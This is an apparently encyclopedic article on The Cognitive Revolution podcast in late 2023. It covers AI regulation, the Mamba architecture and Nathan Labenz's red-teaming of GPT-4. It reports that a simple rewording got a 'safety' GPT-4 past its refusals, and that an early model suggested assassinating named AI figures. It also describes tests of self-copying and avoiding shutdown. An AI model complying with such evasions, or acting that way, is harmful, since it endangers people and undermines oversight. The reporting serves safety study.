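# The Cognitive Revolution podcast, October to December 2023

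## The podcast, its host and its episodes that quarter

The Cognitive Revolution is an interview podcast about artificial intelligence. Nathan Labenz, an American entrepreneur, began hosting it in 2023 with Erik Torenberg as co-host. It belongs to Turpentine, a network of podcasts and newsletters that covers technology and business from industry insiders' point of view. Most episodes are conversations of an hour or two between Labenz and a founder or a researcher. The last three months of 2023 were unusually busy for AI news. President Biden signed an executive order on AI, governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss the technology's risks, and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and rehired him within days. On 22 November Labenz told listeners how he had tested GPT-4 for OpenAI the year before.

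GPT-4 is a language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next and can therefore write, answer questions and produce code. Red teaming means testing a model before release by trying to make it behave badly and reporting what happens. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. OpenAI's declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI systems generally smarter than humans. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, including the business that sold its products. The nonprofit's board had the power to dismiss the chief executive and did so on 17 November.

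### Labenz and the idea of an AI scout

Labenz studied chemistry at Harvard and founded several technology products before settling on Waymark, a company whose software turns a customer's text into a video advertisement. He gave his fullest account of how he came to AI on 27 November 2023, in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs its own podcast. He had followed the subject from a distance for about fifteen years. He was among the first readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's early essays on the blog Overcoming Bias, and he thought of advanced AI much like an asteroid strike, as improbable but something somebody should watch for. In 2011 he wrote a simple text classifier by hand, and in 2017 he hired a graduate student to build a text summariser, but these experiments came to little, and he found nothing that decade good enough for Waymark's users.

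That changed with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and more decisively when OpenAI let customers fine-tune its models, or train them further on their own examples. By late 2021 Waymark had a model that could draft a video script. Labenz told Wiblin that the first version "still kind of sucked" but was better than a blank page. He then refocused the company on AI. He cancelled board meetings and invited the directors to an introductory AI course instead, which one of them attended. In 2022 he stepped down as chief executive to lead Waymark's AI research and development. OpenAI was still a small business, with 2022 revenue that Labenz put at 25 to 30 million dollars. Waymark had become known there for giving useful feedback, and OpenAI let it into a preview programme for customers, where Labenz first saw GPT-4.

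A video advertisement needs a script, pictures to go with each part of it and a voice to read it, so Labenz had to keep comparing language models, vision models and speech generators. He did not care who made them so long as they worked. This habit led to what he calls AI scouting, which means trying to keep a coherent view of the whole field, with no major blind spots. He believed he had managed it through 2022 and perhaps into early 2023. By November 2023, he was telling Wiblin that no individual could do it any longer, because everything was moving at once. He estimated that the number of AI papers appearing each month had nearly doubled in a year, after several earlier doublings. He wanted more people to try, and he was beginning to wonder whether an organisation could do it.

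Labenz did not think scouts needed a doctorate. When he replayed the Wiblin interview in the Cognitive Revolution episode *Nathan on The 80,000 Hours Podcast*, he traced his confidence on this point to an 80,000 Hours episode from 2021 with Chris Olah. Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has no doctorate but had become a leader in the study of what goes on inside neural networks. Labenz concluded from the episode that many parts of machine learning were young and that a newcomer could quickly reach the forefront of one.

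The only indication of the show's audience size is Wiblin's remark that, in its first year, it came third among podcasts in a recent survey of AI developers. He did not name the survey or say how many people answered it, and a rank among developers does not show how many people listened. The ranking does suggest that the listeners were people who build things with AI, many of them OpenAI customers, as Labenz was. Labenz knew the company's products from daily use and had commercial reasons to stay on good terms with it, which may have influenced both his praise and his criticism.

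### Twenty-five episodes

*The Cognitive Revolution* (Torenberg and Labenz, 2024), the show's episode listing, describes the podcast as biweekly, which in practice meant about twice a week. The show released 25 episodes between 3 October and 30 December 2023, totalling about 41 hours. The episodes divide by main subject as follows.

| | Products and uses | Research | Safety or policy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
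| October | 6 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| November | 4 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| December | 3 | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Quarter | 13 | 4 | 8 | 25 |

The categories overlap. Half of the 17 November episode covered a Google DeepMind paper on how well language models generalise, and the other half covered the dispute over regulation. Josh Albrecht of the start-up Imbue talked about agents, which are programs that carry out a task over many steps. His episode is listed here under products but could also go under research.

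The show mainly covered products. Labenz talked to Aravind Srinivas, whose search engine Perplexity was by then answering millions of queries a day, and to James Yu, who had faced a backlash for building the fiction-writing tool Sudowrite. Other guests came from companies that sold databases for AI applications, synthetic data, self-driving software and a model meant to recognise emotion. Mark Humphries, a historian at Wilfrid Laurier University in Canada, got in touch because an earlier episode had helped him overcome some obstacles in his archival work, and Labenz invited him on. In two of the four research episodes, Labenz and Trey Kollmer surveyed new papers. In a third, Nora Ammann explained what we might learn about AI from biological and social systems.

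Only one October episode was mainly about safety or policy, compared with seven of the sixteen in November and December. Labenz discussed the executive order with Flo Crivello, founder of the start-up Lindy, on 3 November, and the Altman affair on 22 November. In December he spoke with Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI systems, and with the investor Balaji Srinivasan about how people might control AI. The news clearly accounts for part of the shift, but Labenz was already interested in the subject. On 22 September he had spoken for more than two hours with three Carnegie Mellon researchers who study attacks on language models.

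Three of the December episodes came from other shows. Labenz was the guest in two of them, an episode of Dan Shipper's series on how people use ChatGPT and the almost four-hour first part of the conversation with Wiblin. In the third, the economist Samuel Hammond talked about AGI and institutions on the Future of Life Institute's podcast. Largely because of these long conversations, safety and policy took up nearly 16 of the quarter's 41 hours.

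### Jailbreaks, DevDay and Mamba

The 13 October episode, *The AI Scouting Report*, was a lecture by Labenz, without a guest. It was part of a series he also published as a course on YouTube, and was meant to teach listeners in 90 minutes what a good high-school course would. Labenz covered jailbreaks and, for most of the episode, what developers could do about them. He explained two new lines of research that examine the model's internals instead of judging it by its answers.

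The first was representation engineering. Researchers give a model pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one calling for honesty and one for deceit, and record the model's internal activity each time. The difference between the recordings is a pattern that represents the concept. Researchers can then watch for that pattern while the model runs, which may reveal a jailbreak in progress, or strengthen or weaken it to change what the model does.

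The second, which took up over a third of the episode, was a paper Anthropic had just published on dictionary learning. A single unit in a neural network usually responds to many unrelated things, so examining the network unit by unit explains little. Anthropic's method rewrites the units' activity as a combination of features. There are many more features than there are units, and most of them respond to one recognisable thing. The researchers had done this on a very small model, and it was still an open question that autumn whether it would work on one the size of GPT-4.

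OpenAI held DevDay, its first developer conference, on 6 November. Two days later Labenz released *OpenAI DevDay*, an interview about business with Logan Kilpatrick, who ran OpenAI's developer relations. The episode's chapter list starts with the question of how many start-ups OpenAI had just killed, since several of the products it announced did what start-ups had been selling. These included GPTs, which were versions of ChatGPT that users could customise for their own purposes, and a store for offering them. OpenAI also offered to build custom models for companies, at two to three million dollars each.

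Labenz asked Kilpatrick how such a store related to AGI. They discussed OpenAI's policy of releasing its technology in steps so that society could adapt to each one, why the company had not yet enabled some abilities of agents, such as planning, and whether the internet was ready for agents. More than an hour into the 76-minute episode, they spent about four minutes on red teaming, jailbreaks and rewards for people who report security flaws. The episode came nine days before the board dismissed Altman.

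On 22 December, The Cognitive Revolution released *Emergency Pod* (2023), an unscheduled monologue of two and a half hours about Mamba, a new design for language models that Albert Gu and Tri Dao had published that month. Nearly every well-known language model at the time, including GPT-4, was a transformer. A transformer keeps a record of every token (a word or piece of a word) it has processed, and uses the whole record to process each new one. As the Kempner Institute's *Repeat After Me* explains, the memory and computation needed for each new token therefore grow in proportion to the length of the text, and the computation for the whole text grows with the square of its length. A text ten times as long takes about a hundred times as much computation.

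A state space model keeps something a transformer does not have: a running summary of fixed size, called the state. It reads in order and updates the summary at every step. In the simplest form,

h(t) = A·h(t−1) + B·x(t)  and  y(t) = C·h(t),

where x(t) is the new input, h(t) the state and y(t) the output. A governs how much of the old summary survives, B how much of the new input goes in, and C what the model reads out. The state is as large after a million tokens as after ten, so each further token costs the same.

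In earlier state space models, A, B and C stayed the same whatever the input was. Gu told Labenz in July 2024, in The Cognitive Revolution episode *The State Space Model Revolution, with Albert Gu*, that these models worked well on sound and video but poorly on language. Mamba makes A, B and C depend on the input, so the model can store a name and ignore a filler word. Gu had been trying to do this since about 2020, but for years training such a model took too much computation. He described the difference from the transformer as "intelligent compression" instead of trying to remember everything.

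Labenz was always watching for discoveries that could change the whole field, and he thought Mamba was one. Other designs had already avoided the quadratic growth in computation, but he judged Mamba the first to do so and also beat transformers on important measures. If it held up at scale, models might have something like a long-term memory. He announced the end of the transformer era and the start of an era of mixed architectures, and spent the last part of the episode on what this might mean for AI safety and for understanding how models work internally. Others were excited too, and *State-space LLMs*, an Interconnects essay from the same weeks, reported that designs without the transformer's attention mechanism had "absolutely blitzed the AI community".

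There were good reasons for doubt. A summary of fixed size has to leave things out, and researchers at the Kempner Institute found that transformers are better at copying text they have been given. In the March 2024 episode *Mamba-Palooza*, Labenz himself pointed out that the language experiments used small models and small datasets, and that the result of any comparison depends on how much work the researchers put into the transformer they compared against. He had also mistakenly believed that the size of a chip's fast memory limited the size of the state. While preparing and recording the July interview, he learned that the limit was the speed of the computation, and he told his listeners about the mistake.

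The number of papers that followed supported his remark about scouting more than he could have expected. Labenz and Jason Meaux, a fellow scout, bet on how many Mamba papers would appear in two weeks of February 2024. Labenz set the line at five and a half but soon had to raise it to 14, and the final count was 13. By July, Meaux had 267 papers and projects on his list.

Labenz's announcement about mixed architectures has held up better than his other one. By 2026, state space models were used in large language models but had not replaced the transformer. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super contains Mamba layers, and *Mamba-3 Part 2*, on Dao's website, derives a third version of Mamba. Gu taught a family of state space models in April 2026, according to the lecture notes *Session 3* (2026).

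## The executive order, the Bletchley summit and the argument over regulation

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, and two days later the British government opened the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Labenz discussed the order on the show that week and returned to the argument over it on 17 November.

### What the order and the summit did

The order ran to more than a hundred pages and covered subjects ranging from visas for AI researchers to the labelling of synthetic images. The argument on the podcast was mostly about section 4.2, which directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies that were developing very large models or planned to (Federal Register, 2023). A company had to report its current and planned training, how it protected the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft, and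 the results of its red teaming. Until the government had written guidance on red teaming, those results had to include any tests the company had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events and the model's ability to copy itself.

These duties applied to models trained using more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report those as well. At its full theoretical speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, though real training runs are slower. The Commerce Department could change the thresholds. Section 4.2 did not require companies to ask permission to train or release a model.

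The section drew its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. A policy brief from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, called this an overreach because earlier presidents had used the act for shortages of physical goods and production crises.

The Bletchley summit produced a statement of intent that imposed no legal duties. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, warns that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. It commits the signatories to study the risks together and develop their own policies. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to it, including the United States and China. On the second day, a group of governments and ten AI companies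 issued a statement on testing models. The UK's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as ten countries and the European Union, but not China.

### Crivello's exception for AI

Crivello, who was building an AI assistant at Lindy, described himself in *Lindy AI Founder Flo Crivello on Biden's Executive Order and AI Safety* (3 November) as a libertarian who opposed regulation almost everywhere. While working at Uber, he had seen cartels and regulatory capture, in which companies bend their industry's rules in their own favour, usually to keep competitors out. He thought many groups would happily shrink the economy to get a larger share of it. He expected AI regulation to go the same way, with politicians getting 90% of it wrong and vested interests profiting. He supported it anyway, because he thought human extinction might be at stake.

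Opponents of the order said that the leading AI companies were using talk of extinction for regulatory capture. Crivello replied that OpenAI's founders had started the company because they feared extinction, before there was an industry to capture. That is a fair answer about their motives, but rules can protect established companies whatever the motives behind them, and Crivello had just predicted that these rules would. A better defence is that the order's high threshold placed the reporting duty on the largest developers and spared their small competitors. The charge has more force against Crivello's separate proposal to stop companies from publishing the weights of their models, because this would have removed the free alternatives to OpenAI's products. The order only called for a public consultation on publishing weights.

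Crivello also called AI a new form of life. Labenz, who distrusts analogies for AI, asked whether he meant this literally and suggested two tests: whether AI systems can reproduce and whether they are subject to evolution. Crivello said he meant it "pretty literally" but did not take up either test. He argued instead that particles had formed atoms, then molecules, cells and eventually brains. He saw no reason for this to stop at humans, and nothing in physics that rules out a being as far above us as we are above bacteria. This argument supports only the possibility of such a being, not the claim that GPT-4 is alive, and his case for regulation does not depend on that claim. When Labenz asked at the end whether it mattered if AI had experiences, Crivello dismissed the question as unscientific.

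### The threshold, the kill switch and the choice of what to regulate

The order had pleasantly surprised Crivello, who had feared that elderly politicians would regulate something absurd. He thought counting training operations made sense, and Labenz thought 10^26 was a reasonable threshold. Both recognized that it would become outdated, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Crivello also expected researchers to find loopholes, for instance by using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) where the rules were written only for fine-tuning. Labenz mentioned proposals for a threshold that falls over time, but he doubted that people would accept rules for technology nobody had invented yet.

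Crivello did not believe that reports from companies would ever make a superintelligence safe, so he wanted a kill switch. Every high-end AI chip would contain a small receiver, and a central authority could shut all of them down at once if an AI system went rogue. Ideally, the shutdown would be automatic. Labenz asked how it would work, since nobody would want to depend on the night staff at each data centre. Crivello pointed to GPS receivers, which cost about a dollar and pick up signals from space, but he knew of little research on the idea. He admitted that a superintelligence might hack the chips or the satellites first. Satellite signals are also weak indoors, an owner could shield the chips, and anyone who stole or forged the shutdown signal could switch off much of the world's AI computing. Crivello did establish that a regulator would know where to start, because the supply of chips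 depends on very few companies. He named Nvidia, which designs them, TSMC, which makes them, and ASML, which builds the machines TSMC uses.

Labenz then raised a popular alternative, which is to regulate the uses of models but not their development. A medical product, for example, would come under medical rules. Crivello replied that the more damage a thing can do, the weaker the case for regulating only its use. We let anyone buy a fork and punish those who stab people with it, but opinions differ about doing the same with assault rifles, and nobody would do it with enriched uranium. He added that there are far too many applications to watch, since "any kid in their garage can build one".

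The argument is sound if powerful models are like uranium, which his opponents dispute. It is strongest for harms that need no application, such as a thief copying the weights or a model escaping its developer's control. For a wrong diagnosis, medical rules would do more good than a rule based on the number of training operations. Crivello and Labenz both ran companies that built applications, so rules for models and chips would mostly have applied to other companies.

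### AGI in two to eight years, and China

Crivello thought AGI was more likely than not within two to eight years, and expected superintelligence within thirty. He thought things would probably go well, but said that even a 10% chance of everyone dying would be worth talking about. He used AGI in an unusual sense, to mean an AI that can improve itself, use the improvement to improve itself further, and so on. It would only need to be good enough to improve its own abilities somewhat, even if it was no better than the average human researcher. He believed GPT-4 already had the necessary reasoning ability and the rest was engineering. If GPT-4 could not do it, he was sure GPT-5 would.

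Labenz was not convinced. He doubted how well GPT-4 understood the world, because it could not reliably play noughts and crosses. But he was struck by a recent result from Nvidia's Eureka project, in which GPT-4 wrote better scoring rules for training simulated robot hands than human experts did. He also described a Microsoft experiment in which a program for improving software worked repeatedly on its own code. It found some advanced search methods before its improvement levelled off.

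That levelling off is the weak point in Crivello's forecast. A model that helps its developers write code already makes a positive difference to its successor, so his definition is easy to meet. The runaway growth he feared would also require each round of improvement to lead to another at least as large, and he offered only early signs of that. His forecast range is November 2025 to November 2031.

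On China, Labenz asked whether it was naive to hope for cooperation and answered that there was little choice but to try. Crivello was more confident. He argued that people who say rivals can never coordinate have learned only the first lesson of game theory, and that cooperation becomes possible when a few players deal with each other repeatedly, as governments do. If cooperation failed, America could make Nvidia put kill switches in the chips it sold to China, or stop the sales. This fallback is coercion, and it would give China a strong reason to make its own chips. The outcome at Bletchley fits a more modest hope, since China accepted a general statement about risk but was not part of the one about testing.

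### Labenz: adopt quickly, scale slowly

Labenz considers himself an accelerationist on most subjects, meaning that he wants technology developed and adopted faster, with few restrictions. In his essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?*, he calls himself "an adoption accelerationist and a hyper-scaling pauser". He wanted people to use existing AI as widely as possible, but saw no reason to rush to train a model a hundred times bigger than GPT-4 while people were still learning what GPT-4 could do. He thought scaling might make sense again once researchers could control such models and show that they were reliable. In the meantime, he suggested that anyone training above 10^26 operations should have to allow public red teaming.

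Labenz's favourite example was the self-driving car. He drove a 2002 Chevrolet Trailblazer and had sworn to replace it only with a car that drove itself. He told Crivello he had borrowed a neighbour's Tesla to take his 90-year-old grandmother home, four hours each way, with a laptop belted into the back seat to film the drive. The car made a few mistakes. It failed to see a stop sign hidden by a tree, and at the end of a motorway exit it stopped for a sign meant for another road, which he thought was its most dangerous mistake. He concluded that somebody should trim the tree and put a blinder on the sign. It annoyed him that California had halted the robotaxi company Cruise over a single accident and that Cruise had then stopped its cars nationwide. He didn't mention that the state had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

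Two weeks later, in the 17 November episode, *AI Discourse Deranged*, Labenz had better evidence. Waymo, another robotaxi company, and the insurer Swiss Re had compared insurance claims. In 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had caused no injury claims, while human drivers cause 1.11 per million miles. At the human rate there would have been about four, and the chance of none would have been between 1% and 2%. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was less than a quarter of the human rate. He did not know how often Waymo's staff had stepped in remotely. Labenz also wanted patients to have immediate access to GPT-4's image-reading version for a second opinion. A Harvard study had found that it beat human respondents on 934 difficult medical image cases, though it sometimes missed obvious diagnoses.

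Labenz's two positions are consistent but hard to separate in practice. Customers' spending on current models helps fund future ones, and by his account OpenAI's revenue had grown nearly a hundredfold in a year. He was vague about where the pause should begin. He described the order's threshold as about ten times GPT-4's training computation, which would put a model trained with a hundred times GPT-4's computation at around 10^27 operations. On 3 November he said his gut feeling was that GPT-5 would probably be fine, but that he had no idea about later models. He also took seriously OpenAI's objection that chips would keep improving during a pause, making progress more sudden when it resumed.

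### The quarrel of 17 November

Labenz and Torenberg recorded the 17 November episode because two arguments on social media had irritated Labenz. One was about a paper by three researchers at Google DeepMind, who had trained a small transformer to predict the next point on straight lines and sine curves. The model learned both tasks and could identify which one applied, but it failed on the sum of a line and a sine curve. A post claiming that transformers "cannot generalize beyond their training data" reached a very large audience, and several well-known figures in AI took the claim to mean that the excitement about language models was over.

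Labenz thought this was absurd. The model was a toy that had never seen any language, and anyone could watch ChatGPT combine two ideas, such as Shakespeare's style and a 1990s basketball team. Within days an independent programmer, Samuel Müller, had repeated the experiment with random noise added to the training points, and his model handled the combined curves much better. More importantly, Labenz argued, training data contains so much that a model could surpass us without going beyond it. GPT-4 could already work in more languages than any person, and it had learned them all from that data. He also thought that if models are limited by what is missing from their training data, as the original finding suggested, developers could leave out advanced virology to make it harder for someone to design a pathogen.

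Labenz suspected that people had spread the claim because they opposed the executive order, and he asked them to separate the question of what AI can do from the question of what to do about it. His evidence for their motive was thin, because it came from one anonymous account that had written that the order would look more and more foolish. He admitted that the others who spread the claim might not agree.

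The second argument was over voluntary commitments on responsible AI. The investor Hemant Taneja had announced that more than 35 venture capital firms and 15 companies had signed them. The signatories promised internal governance, appropriate transparency, forecasts of risks and benefits, testing, and continuing improvement. Labenz had not signed, because he dislikes taking oaths, but he thought most of the commitments were ordinary good practice. The reaction was furious. Balaji Srinivasan, the investor who came on the show that December, called the commitments a capitulation and wrote: "We will fight government control over compute with everything we have."

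The best-known opponent of AI regulation was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. He appeared in neither episode, and Torenberg argued his case for him. Torenberg called the commitments "a Trojan horse or a wedge" for a body that could decide who may innovate. Andreessen liked to ask how much would never have existed if people in the 1990s had needed to register with a committee before starting a website. Torenberg said social media companies had been apologetic and reasonable, and their critics had crushed them for it. He also said people notice a death caused by a self-driving car or a drug but not the lives it saves, so somebody has to keep reminding them.

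Labenz agreed about the unseen lives and had just made the same argument about Waymo. But he replied that no such committee had ever existed, and that the order was one reporting requirement, which would affect perhaps five to ten companies in the following year. He also thought the fury was bad tactics. Surveys showed that voters of both parties wanted the government to act on AI, and he thought the industry was inviting heavier regulation by attacking its own members for promising to test their products. He said a self-driving car company that responded to a fatal accident by saying that some people were going to die would be out of business at once. Torenberg conceded that accelerationists would do better to propose their own standards.

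Labenz ended by asking why, if there was nothing to worry about, AI companies should not accept ordinary product liability, under which makers pay for the harm their products do. This is a good question for someone who says AI is harmless, but it is less useful for the disasters Labenz himself feared, because the damage could exceed anything a company could pay.

### What became of the threshold

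President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. By then, the 10^26 threshold had appeared in state bills. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, combined it with a training cost above $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. SB 53 uses the same threshold and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards it, according to the law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

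New York and Illinois have since copied the definition, and their laws take effect on 1 January 2027. All three states put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies have to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes this concept as virtually the same in each state. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also requires yearly independent audits from 2028.

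The states thus closed the reinforcement learning loophole that Crivello had worried about, but they did not solve the problem of better algorithms. *California SB 53* (2025; text held by the Emerging Technology Observatory) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

These laws make Torenberg's wedge argument look stronger than it did in 2023. The federal rule disappeared without being expanded, but the states adopted its threshold and attached more duties to it. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* even contains something like the register Andreessen imagined. Large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs before they may operate a frontier model in the state. However, the revenue test exempts the small start-ups that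 his story about websites was meant to protect.

Congress may still replace all of this. Pozza, Scott and White, lawyers who summarised the New York law, point out that it conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal law instead of differing state laws.

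## Labenz's account of testing GPT-4 in 2022

Labenz told the story of his work on GPT-4 in an essay and an episode with Torenberg in November 2023. They recorded the episode at noon Pacific time on 21 November, before Altman's return was settled, and released it the next day. 80,000 Hours later published a transcript of the first hour. Labenz had already told part of the story in late March 2023, two weeks after GPT-4's launch, in The Cognitive Revolution's *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*.

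All three versions are Labenz's own recollection. He kept the people he dealt with anonymous, and he warned that he had gone over the most important conversation so often that his memory of it might be "a corrupted image". OpenAI listed him among its outside testers when it released GPT-4, which confirms that he took part.

### From customer to tester

Early in 2022 Waymark signed up for an OpenAI programme that cost a couple of thousand dollars a month and came with an account manager and technical help. In late August, OpenAI emailed some customers access to a new model under a code name. Labenz was in bed when the email arrived at midnight his time, and he stayed up for hours trying the model. It succeeded at two tasks that earlier models had failed. It wrote Waymark's video scripts without any examples to copy, and when he asked for seven-word opening lines for children's stories, every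 line had exactly seven words.

OpenAI then interviewed Labenz as a customer and asked whether the model might be useful in knowledge work. He replied that he already preferred it to going to a doctor. The interviewer was more cautious, because earlier models had seemed important inside OpenAI but made little impression outside it. Labenz thought OpenAI did not understand what it had made. He asked whether there was a safety review he could join, and the company invited him to the red team, its group of outside testers.

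He was disappointed by what he found there. In the essay, Labenz wrote that the group had about 30 people, that only half of them were engaged, and that most had little skill at writing prompts. Many of their prompts kept the model from reasoning step by step, so the testers underestimated it. One tester reported no improvement over GPT-3. OpenAI gave little guidance and told the testers not to run benchmarks, the standard sets of questions for comparing models. Labenz got around this rule by typing in benchmark questions one at a time. He dropped his other work and tested the model for two months, 80 hours a week, without pay. For a while he wrote half the posts in the group's channel.

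The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen other members of the red team, who had each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. Most had earned about $100 an hour. Labenz spent well over 600 hours on it in two months, at least fifteen times as long as any of them. Some of what he took for a lack of engagement was probably the normal pace of people OpenAI had hired for a few days' work. Their short hours don't explain the lack of guidance he complained about, which would have mattered even more to people with so little time.

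### What the model could do

Labenz tested the model's professional knowledge by re-enacting his own past appointments, so that he could compare its advice with the advice he had received. In one test he described a lump of white material that an eccentric dentist had once stuck to the back of his tooth. The model replied that this did not sound like standard practice and listed what the material might be. It mentioned that dentists harden one such material with ultraviolet light, which Labenz then remembered happening. It recommended much the same treatment as the dentist who eventually removed the lump.

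He concluded that GPT-4 was better than the average person at most tasks and close to experts on routine ones, but that it made no discoveries. For example, it could write code to order a chemical synthesis from an automated laboratory, but it could not find a new cancer drug. His tests were suited to comparing GPT-4 with people, since he chose cases with a known answer and judged the results himself. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) similarly reported human-level performance on some difficult professional and academic tests.

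Labenz also tested whether the model could pursue a goal by itself. With the model's help, he wrote a program that let it run code, search the web and hand parts of a task to new copies of itself. The model understood the setup at once but kept making small mistakes. For example, shortly after Queen Elizabeth II died, he asked whether she was still alive. The model found the right web pages, but it searched their headlines for one exact phrase, failed to find it and concluded that she was alive. It then checked its own work and approved the answer.

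The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to look into this risk, used a similar program to test whether GPT-4 could make money, copy itself to new servers and avoid being shut down. The center found the model ineffective at these tasks. Labenz considered this stronger evidence than his own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a companion to the technical report, acknowledges that the test was limited because the center could not train the model further for the task and never had the final version.

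### A purely helpful model

The first version Labenz tested would do whatever he asked. He attributed this to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. The procedure, as OpenAI describes it in the system card, starts with a model that can already predict text. People write sample answers for the model to imitate, then rank several of the model's answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. Finally, the language model produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model towards higher scores.

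This procedure does not distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. If the raters reward an answer for satisfying the request, a clear plan for a crime scores as high as a clear recipe. Labenz called the result a purely helpful model, meaning one trained to satisfy any request and not trained to refuse harmful ones. It wrote racist material and helped plan attacks. When he played a radical who wanted to slow down AI, it eventually suggested assassinating leading figures in the field, and when he asked which ones, it gave names and reasons. In November 2023 he was not sure he had ever described this exchange in public, but he had done so at length that March.

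Labenz concluded from this that ability and control are separate achievements. OpenAI had made a very capable model and trained it to be eager to help, and neither step had made it safe. In March he went further and suggested that RLHF for helpfulness alone might be worse than no RLHF, because it makes a model's dangerous knowledge easy to access. OpenAI's experience gives this some support. Its expert testers had found it hard to elicit the behaviour they were looking for from the model before fine-tuning, so the company did not build its safety analysis around that version.

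Two facts complicate Labenz's account. First, OpenAI later produced refusals with largely the same method, by telling its raters to reward them, so control took extra work but not a different kind of technology. Second, Labenz said he had used GPT-4-early, OpenAI's name for the early version of GPT-4 before most of its safety training, but OpenAI describes that model as overcautious in some ways. The technical report includes an early version's refusal to say where to buy cheap cigarettes. Either the name covers several versions, or the model was less consistently obedient than Labenz remembered.

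### The "safety" version

Late in the project, OpenAI gave the testers a version labelled "safety" and told them to expect it to refuse every unsafe category of request. In the essay, Labenz wrote only that it failed his standard test, a question about killing as many people as possible. In the episode, he said the new version refused the plain question but answered after a change to the wording that he considered too simple to call a jailbreak. Every similar trick he tried worked within minutes.

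He reported this, but OpenAI's staff could not reproduce the problem, so they asked whether he was sure he was using the new model. He sent them screenshots. This exchange worried him more than the failure did. An early safety measure may well fail, but the people responsible for the model had not found a weakness that he had found without any special skill.

### The questions and the board member

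Labenz had been asking OpenAI whether it had set conditions that GPT-4 must meet before release, and what would happen if later, more powerful models still could not be controlled. Staff told him that the version he was testing was not final and that no launch was imminent, but that they could not discuss anything else. In the November essay, OpenAI declines to answer, whereas in the November episode Labenz recalled staff assuring him that they had a plan for future models and asking him to trust them. The episode's account is fairer to OpenAI, although Labenz could not assess a plan that nobody would describe to him.

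Labenz advised OpenAI to release GPT-4. He expected it to do far more good than harm, and he thought even the purely helpful version was too weak to help anyone cause a catastrophe. But he also told the company that it was nowhere near having the model under control, and that without progress on safety the next generation might be too dangerous to release. New models were arriving about every 18 months, and he thought their power was growing faster than the company's ability to control them. He told the staff they were putting him in an uncomfortable position and that he might have to tell someone more senior. They neither encouraged him nor told him not to.

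Labenz consulted a few friends and contacts in AI safety research. They had heard rumours about GPT-4 but no reliable summary of its abilities, so he gave them one. They shared his concern and advised him not to take it outside the company. They said some members of OpenAI's board were known to care about long-term safety and would take him seriously. One of the people he consulted put him in touch with a board member.

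Labenz had expected to discuss the model with someone who knew it. The board member had seen a demonstration and heard that GPT-4 was strong, but had never used it. As Labenz remembers it, the board member said, "I'm confident I could get access to it if I wanted to." Labenz, who had been using the model for two months as a customer of the company, was astonished. He urged the board member to try it and to find out why control of the model was falling behind its ability. The board member thanked him and promised to look into it.

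Soon afterwards the staff who ran the red team called him to a video meeting. They had heard that he was talking to people outside OpenAI, and they removed him from the project. He later worked out that another tester he had consulted had told them. He believed this person feared that news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. Labenz disagreed, but OpenAI had the same fear, and in the system card it cited the danger of a race as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch.

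The board member then told Labenz in a final note that OpenAI's staff had said he was guilty of "indiscretions", a word he remembers exactly. The board member would pursue the matter internally from then on. According to the essay, the staff had also said that Labenz was not to be trusted. In the episode, but not in the essay, Labenz says the board member promised to keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely.

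Labenz thinks he behaved responsibly because he had not gone to the press or posted anything online. OpenAI still had a real grievance, because he had described an unreleased product to several outsiders before he reached the board. He does not say in either account of his removal what he had agreed to keep confidential. But OpenAI had given its testers no way to escalate a concern, so any tester who wanted to raise one with the board had to find a private way to reach it. Nothing in the episode indicates that the staff disputed his findings when they dismissed him.

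In March 2023, Labenz described a worrying model and a secretive company, but he did not mention that a board member had not tried the model or that he had lost his own access to it. He told Torenberg that he had sent reports to the project's staff and to other OpenAI leaders, and that "eventually the program wound down", though it had wound down only for him. In November he explained that he had not wanted to seem to be attacking OpenAI, and that Waymark was proud of its place on the company's website.

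### OpenAI's account of its testing

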